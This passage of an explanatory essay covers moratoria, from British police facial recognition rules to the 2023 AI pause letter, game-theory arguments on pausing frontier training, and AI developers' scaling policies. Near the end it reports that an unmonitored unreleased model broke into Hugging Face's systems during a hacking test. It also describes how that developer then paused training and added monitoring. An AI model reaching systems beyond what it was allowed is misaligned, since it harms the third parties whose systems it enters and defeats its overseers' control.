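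It is harder to tell how much the cameras reduce crime. The Home Office, the interior ministry, credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests and cites a 10.5 per cent fall in overall crime in the area from the previous year. Without figures for similar areas without cameras, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that did not directly lead to any arrests.

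The Met continued to expand its use of live facial recognition regardless, announcing in June 2026 that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

### What the National Physical Laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live system used by the Met and South Wales Police and published the results in 2023. About 400 volunteers walked past cameras among ordinary crowds. With a threshold of 0.6 and 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference at that setting between ethnic groups or between men and women. At lower thresholds, false matches fell disproportionately on Black people.

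The Met says it never sets the match threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64. The system's fairness therefore depends partly on a threshold that the police choose and no statute sets.

The laboratory found a much larger bias in the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match, and the results were published in December 2025. At one setting, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent.

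The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. A month later, after forces complained of losing leads, the chiefs reversed the decision. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that a replacement algorithm had tested as accurate and unbiased, and that forces could start introducing it in 2027.

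### The Met's own rules survive a challenge

In September 2024 the Met adopted a new policy on live facial recognition. It permits deployments only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. They must first weigh the effects on people's rights, including whether the cameras might deter a lawful protest.

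Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion. Police had stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him with a picture of his brother. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

The two lost in April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court found the policy's safeguards "materially different" from those criticised in Bridges. The court considered only whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, because the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing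 left significant questions unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

The Met thus satisfied the High Court with rules that it had written and could change. After the victory, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, urged Parliament to enable such technology rather than "over-regulate" it.

### The law promised in November 2026

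The government began consulting on a specific law in December 2025. The policing minister told Parliament that the government wanted to "support its adoption with a clearer legal framework", according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the government responded almost 38 weeks later, on 4 November.

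In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office proposes a statute that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties when they use facial recognition and similar technologies. The statute would apply in England and Wales to law enforcement and some safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Shops and other businesses that use the technology against crime would have a separate code.

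The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the main requirements. Use would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. Police could use it only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This condition is easy to meet, because a force with thousands of names on its watchlist could believe this of almost any busy street. The AI Act, by contrast, requires police to target a specific person.

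A new independent watchdog would replace several existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The watchdog would have to show that a force had broken the rules, whereas under Ryder's moratorium police would have had to wait until the rules existed.

The government has given no start date for the framework, which it plans to include in a Police Reform Bill. Ministers had not put the bill before Parliament by mid-November 2026. They intend to consult the new watchdog when they write the code of practice, so the binding code that Ryder wanted before any further use may be among the last parts to be finished.

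William Webster, who currently oversees this field as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. But in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He had also seen police forces using live facial recognition in different ways. He called the legislation urgent because the technology was spreading rapidly.

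Civil liberties groups object to the scanning itself as well as to the gaps in the law. Big Brother Watch (2025) called live facial recognition "a mass surveillance tool" that risked making London feel like an open prison. In the *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), the group complained that the technology had spread among police and businesses without specific legislation. In June 2026 it asked the Met to stop using it until Parliament passed a law. That month several digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint list of the minimum protections they wanted in the statute, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

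Meanwhile the Home Office has paid £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. The day after the government's response, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the department was considering using the technology for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

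### Do safeguards need a pause?

In Britain, the Met adopted rules on watchlists and locations, and the government promised a statute, while police were using the cameras. This contradicts the strongest version of an argument some supporters of moratoria make, that governments will write safeguards only if police cannot use the technology without them. Continued use also produced evidence that volunteers could not have supplied, such as the transport police's disappointing results.

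Pressure on the police still mattered. Bridges had shown that a force without clear rules could lose in court. Where no court had intervened, as with searches of custody photographs, police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce a known bias, then lowered it again because the higher threshold produced fewer leads.

Delay also suited the police and the Home Office, who already had the technology. They could keep adding vans while campaigners waited for the law, but under Ryder's moratorium they would have needed a bill to continue. The arrests also make strict limits harder to pass, because a minister who proposes such limits now has to explain which of the 2,100 arrests police should have forgone.

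None of this shows that a pause would have worked better. Britain did not adopt Ryder's proposal in 2022, so there is no outcome to compare. If it had, Parliament might have passed a good law within a year, or it might have let the moratorium lapse without one, as California did. Britain also had a well-funded campaign group willing to sue and courts that enforce a human rights convention, and police elsewhere may face neither.

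Britain also had a partial pause. South Wales Police, the force that lost in court, largely stopped live deployments for more than two years and cited the laboratory's tests when it resumed. At least some of the evidence on bias therefore arrived while the force that most needed it had largely stopped live use.

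## The 2023 letter and the difference between pausing a use and pausing training

Facial recognition moratoria stopped people from using software that already existed, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked AI developers not to build their next generation of systems. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer paused.

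### What the institute asked for

During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no rule for ending it, so a company that resumed after six months without any protocols would still have met the letter's request on timing. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) restated the request as a pause "until" developers had the protocols in place, which made it a conditional moratorium.

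To lift the pause, developers had to demonstrate technically that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for a criminal conviction, and nobody in 2023 had a test that could meet it for a large language model. The institute cited as a precedent an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This is a much weaker standard, which cars meet even though thousands of people die in them every year.

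The letter did not specify who could lift the pause. Outside experts would oversee the protocols, but the institute did not say who would appoint them or whether they could keep a company from resuming. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange that quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but it did not say which governments, by when or under what law. The April brief was more practical, proposing that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and that chips carry software to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

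It was also unclear what the pause would stop. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so only OpenAI knew the threshold.

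According to an outside estimate in the April brief, training GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as training the next largest model. If that was right, every other developer could have made its biggest training run several times larger without reaching the limit. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up, including companies that employed some of the signatories.

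OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out. He probably meant plugins, which let the model browse the web and run code, and which a limit on training would not have restricted.

### Six months without a pause

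OpenAI came closest to pausing, but not because of the letter. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If he was right, the leading developer did not train a successor to GPT-4 before the letter's six months ended on 22 September. But OpenAI had not promised to pause, and outsiders could not check whether it was training GPT-5 or distinguish a pause from a gap between training runs. In February, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from chip sales that GPT-5 was already in training.

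Others sped up, and Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) called the pause "more like a firing gun". Google was building Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. In September Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

By late May, the Future of Life Institute itself saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" (*FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk*, 2023). It was responding to a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The heads of two leading laboratories thus publicly agreed with the institute about the danger while their companies kept developing AI.

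No government imposed the moratorium the institute had wanted as a fallback. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, which Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called "not nearly up to the task", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI for November. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complaining of photo opportunities and pointing out that no new laws had passed.

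Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti (2023) in September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down (*Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). The letter did well by that measure, since senators held hearings and polls showed wide public support for a slowdown. But Tegmark described this aim after the pause had failed, and the letter had demanded that developers stop "immediately". Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had cost its organisers credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on developers.

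### The critics who pointed to present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. The letter's first reference is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, whose four listed authors responded within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that harm follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They said the institute had directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and passed over the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

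They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. They wanted laws that require developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had taken.

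The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They wrote that a pause on new models "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models". They gave the example of the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection law.

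When governments turned to frontier AI, human rights groups made the same complaint. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch and 86 other organisations urged Congress to focus on AI's current effects (Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023)). Before the British summit, Amnesty International's *Global/UK* (2023) warned that talk of "existential threats" should not come at the expense of people AI was already harming. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests and expanding surveillance first among the real dangers.

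The critics were right that a training pause would not have helped someone like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after ordinary facial recognition software misidentified him. But some of the harms they listed do occur during training. Developers collect artists' work to train models, and Kapoor and Narayanan noted that workers earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. A pause would have interrupted both practices for the largest new models, but it would not have compensated the people already affected.

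The institute replied in its FAQs that concerns about present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive". Its April brief recommended that national agencies keep records of AI incidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error. That recommendation would not pause the use of facial recognition.

It is hard to establish whether alarm about the future crowded out work on present problems. In June 2023, three months after the letter, the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live biometric identification in public places, so lawmakers could evidently attend to both. Britain fits the critics' account better, because ministers hosted a summit on frontier AI while police scanned crowds without a specific law. But the government had already failed to take up Matthew Ryder's proposed moratorium in 2022, the year before the letter.

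### A city's cameras and a country's training runs

The critics were mainly concerned with how people use finished systems, and the institute with the creation of new ones. A moratorium can target either, but it works differently in each case.

| | Pausing police facial recognition | Pausing frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Where harm arises | When police scan, track or arrest someone | Mostly later, if people misuse the new model or lose control of it |
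| Who holds the duty | The police force | The developer, and perhaps its chip and cloud suppliers |
| How visible a breach is | Cameras are visible, database searches are not | Data centres are visible, the work inside them is not |
| How many must comply | One force, for a local benefit | Every developer able to reach the frontier, in every country |
| What one country gains by stopping alone | Protection for its own people at once | Some time, and only if it leads or others follow |
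| What waiting costs | Missed arrests and slower searches for missing people | Delay to whatever benefits the next models would bring |
| Whether knowledge can be recalled | No, but the pause does not depend on it | No, and rivals can build on it |

If a city council orders its police to switch off their facial recognition cameras, the software stops comparing residents' faces with a watchlist that same day. Residents benefit even if every other city keeps its cameras on. An officer may ask a colleague in the next town to run a search, as officers in Austin did, but a dozen such searches leave nearly everyone else in the city still protected. If the council decides it was wrong, it can restore the system in days.

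If a national government orders its developers to stop all training above a set amount of computation, residents will at first have the same chatbots, scams and faulty hiring software as before. The order protects them only by making it less likely that anyone, anywhere, builds a dangerous model. A foreign company that keeps training can sell its model to them over the internet, and a weapon designed with the model's help could reach them too. One capable developer that keeps training could therefore cancel most of the benefit.

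The government also cannot take back what people already know. Researchers have published many of the methods for building large models, and some developers let anyone download their trained models. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, with abilities similar to those of GPT-3, could run on a three-year-old laptop, and they concluded that trying to contain such models was hopeless.

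That argument is much stronger for copying an old model than for training a new one at the frontier. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs. Tegmark noted that few firms make the necessary chips and that the data centres are large enough to detect from space. Frontier training is similar in this way to driftnet fishing, which a few fleets carried out with conspicuous equipment. American police facial recognition is much more scattered, with thousands of departments and dozens of suppliers. But frontier training is harder to identify by sight than driftnet fishing, because a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

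A country that pauses alone may still gain something if its developers are ahead. A developer with a year's lead over its nearest rival can spend that year on safety without falling behind, an option the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). The drawback is that everyone may race to build a lead so that they can use it this way. Carlsmith writes for himself but works at Anthropic, which would be subject to any such pause.

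### If rivals carry on

In 2023 the institute answered worries about foreign competition by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. In the same FAQs, it acknowledged that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". But a pause long enough to finish that work might also let a rival catch up. Tegmark added that the problem of China was "overhyped". He argued that the Chinese government had been stricter with its technology companies than the American government had been with its own, and would not want one of them to build something it could not control.

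Carlsmith tests the common assumption that rivals are bound to race. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 per cent.

Suppose the country values extinction at 0, a future its rival leads at 50, a shared future at 75 and a future it leads itself at 100. If it rushes alone, its expected value is 50 per cent of 100, or 50. If both go slowly, its expected value is 90 per cent of 75, or 67.5. If both rush, assume each is equally likely to be first.

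| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

The country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Trust matters much more in a stag hunt, because a government that assumes its rival will race may rush and so cause the race itself.

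The result depends on the numbers. If the country valued a shared future at only 55, waiting together would be worth 49.5, slightly less than rushing alone, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that does not believe in the danger will rush anyway.

Even willing governments would have trouble checking on each other, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power required halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. At the fast end of the range, the project with a tenth would take less than a year and a half.

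A pause would probably slow these gains, since researchers need large amounts of computing power to test new algorithms, but AI systems that do research could speed them up. Carlsmith thinks governments could maintain a pause for at least a few years by controlling chips and tightening the limit as algorithms improve, but he doubts they could maintain one for decades.

Controlling the research itself would be much harder, because it leaves few physical traces. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective inspections. He also warns that monitoring strict enough to rule out secret AI research would itself be frightening. Governments enforcing such a pause might end up building the kind of surveillance that the human rights moratoria were meant to stop.

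Racing also creates security risks. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that other states may be more likely to take extreme preventive action if they come to see American AI development as a severe threat. This could happen even if AI never gives the United States the decisive advantage they fear. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made the related argument against the pause campaigners that describing AI as all-powerful encourages countries to compete for it.

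Carlsmith nevertheless thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that a pause could help authoritarian governments. If democracies are ahead and stop, they may lose some or all of their lead, and he does not consider the risk of permanent authoritarian rule minor compared with extinction. In 2024, before he changed his view on slowing down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that democracies first secure a clear advantage and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. That plan avoids giving up the lead but requires more racing at the start.

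### Computing power that builds up

A pause on training does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could use all the accumulated chips and improvements at once. Participants in the debate call this an overhang.

Suppose the largest training run would double in size every year without a pause. After a four-year pause that left chip production unaffected, a developer could make a run sixteen times larger than the last one. Safety researchers, who would otherwise have had a chance to study a new model after each doubling, would face the whole increase at once, as would everyone else. Carlsmith lists several ways a pause could backfire, including that such built-up progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it.

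A sudden jump in the size of training runs after a pause can be avoided if the limit rises in steps and each step requires new evidence of safety. Governments could also restrict the supply of chips during the pause, so that companies would have fewer to use when it ended. Either remedy needs an authority that keeps working after the first pause ends. The 2023 letter called for new regulators and for tracking of large pools of computing power, but it did not make the end of the pause depend on them. If governments had not acted within six months, companies that had followed the letter would have been free to start the largest runs they could afford.

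### Time for what?

Amazon paused police sales of Rekognition for a year to give Congress time to act, but Congress passed nothing. Opponents of a training pause expected it to be wasted too, partly because much safety research consists of experiments on capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing comparable to study and relied largely on theory. A freeze on new models might therefore stall the safety research needed to end the freeze.

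The narrower freeze proposed in 2023 would have let researchers keep studying GPT-4, whose inner workings nobody understood well. The institute wanted developers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. Their findings might not have applied to later models with new abilities, so the longer a pause lasts, the more its value depends on how well findings carry over.

Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. AI systems would do much of this research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A government that followed this plan would have to leave the AI systems plenty of computing power during the pause and trust them to help establish whether their successors are safe.

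Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate an international ban, want to use the time to increase human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, even with AI speeding up the biology. A pause of two or three years might suit Carlsmith's plan but would achieve little under theirs, so people who agree on stopping may disagree about how long to stop.

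### A pause that does not end

Most of the precedents in the letter were poor examples of pausing. The institute wrote that society had "hit pause" on human cloning, changes to the DNA that children inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Only gain-of-function research had been formally paused and then resumed. In its FAQs, the institute gave a better example, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where the people who wanted to resume the work also knew how to make it safer.

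Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a September 2023 debate among researchers, forecasters and campaigners who all agreed that AI might destroy humanity but disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible and whether it would help. One of the essays, *AI pause will likely backfire*, warns that a world government strong enough to enforce a global moratorium would increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

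Carlsmith shares part of this concern. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI models without building any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft made by competing companies. No neutral authority exists between countries, so an international pause might depend on one dominant power or a single merged project. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, though developers could then simply wait for those powers to expire.

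Waiting also has a downside. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even a well-run pause of more than a few years is rarely worth it for people alive today. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might be able to prevent many of those deaths. Suppose it could prevent them all. If another year of safety work lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, the delay saves 160 million people in expectation, while 60 million die who could have been saved. If it lowers the risk by only half a point, it saves 40 million, fewer than the 60 million who die during the delay.

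Counting future generations changes the answer. Carlsmith estimates a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year that another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, will end humanity's prospects. A year's delay that cuts AI risk by half a percentage point is then still well worth it. He expects safety research to make each year of delay worthwhile for at least several years, while easy discoveries remain, but nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would remove all other dangers, though it might add some.

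On this reasoning, the time to resume is when another year of waiting no longer adds enough safety. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" and the "broad scientific consensus" that the institute asked for in its 2025 statement on superintelligence are different kinds of test, because neither takes the downsides of delay into account. Carlsmith objects to such absolute standards and prefers restraints that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to qualify for the next level.

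An international pause would make that hard to arrange. To prove that its next model is safe, an American developer might have to show its most valuable algorithms to inspectors, some of whom might work for China. The United States would lose its lead if it shared these secrets, but if it refused, the inspectors couldn't judge whether the model was safe. Carlsmith hopes that AI tools might one day check such evidence without revealing it. Until such tools work, governments could find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on the conditions for restarting.

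## AI companies' promises to pause if safeguards fall behind

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months requested in the pause letter ran out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy described abilities that would make a model dangerous and committed the company to stop training if it could not provide matching safeguards in time. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026, twelve developers had such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

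The companies' safety frameworks set a capability threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold, and what the company will hold back until the safeguards exist. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and precautions against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic first applied these safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold.

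A company with such a policy has declared in advance a moratorium on its own work that starts only if tests suggest danger. The moratorium ends when the company judges that a technical demonstration has shown adequate safety.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic originally said its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, in a commitment quoted by PC Gamer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 version of the policy kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

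However, Anthropic loosened the standards behind its promise. In 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a required sixfold safety margin, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine the right size. In May 2025, about a week before first using ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft mattered little to the risks in question.

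Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

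The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's defenders answered that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Some critics replied that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding.

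Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but the company withdrew its promise before any rival had forced that decision, which gave its competitors one less reason to hold back. In the stag hunt Carlsmith describes, each side waits only if it expects the other to wait.

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has compressed two years of AI progress into one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

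If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the case Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In such a race, the company promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

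### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if that rating was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version instead required adequate safeguards before OpenAI released a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it required them during development too.

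The 2025 version also said that if a competitor released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

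*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found a more basic weakness, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how sure the company has to be. OpenAI had also not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and under the framework it was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them.

Google DeepMind never promised a pause as firmly. Under its 2024 framework, the company would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model came close to a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. By 2025 it had added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the April 2026 version requires an internal body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that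 the model is safe enough, before any broad release. This requirement does not restrict training.

### Who decides that the safeguards suffice

| | Who judges the safeguards | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Publish a review in some cases |
| OpenAI | Its leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Test some models before release |
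| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Little is specified |

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to protect its public mission. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They may publish their criticism, but they cannot stop a release or a training run. More recently, Anthropic has let independent evaluators work inside the company.

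OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations to leadership, AiNews reported. According to an analysis of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version is an improvement but still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

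Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require it to hold back this model. The July 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. No published rule specified what conditions had to be met before a model of that class could go on general sale.

The evidence of danger was real but mixed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The two months gave defenders a head start that may have been useful even if the model was less exceptional than Anthropic believed.

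### OpenAI slows work on Astra

OpenAI's restrictions a few months later covered both training and release. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

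OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

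According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It also concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It would limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

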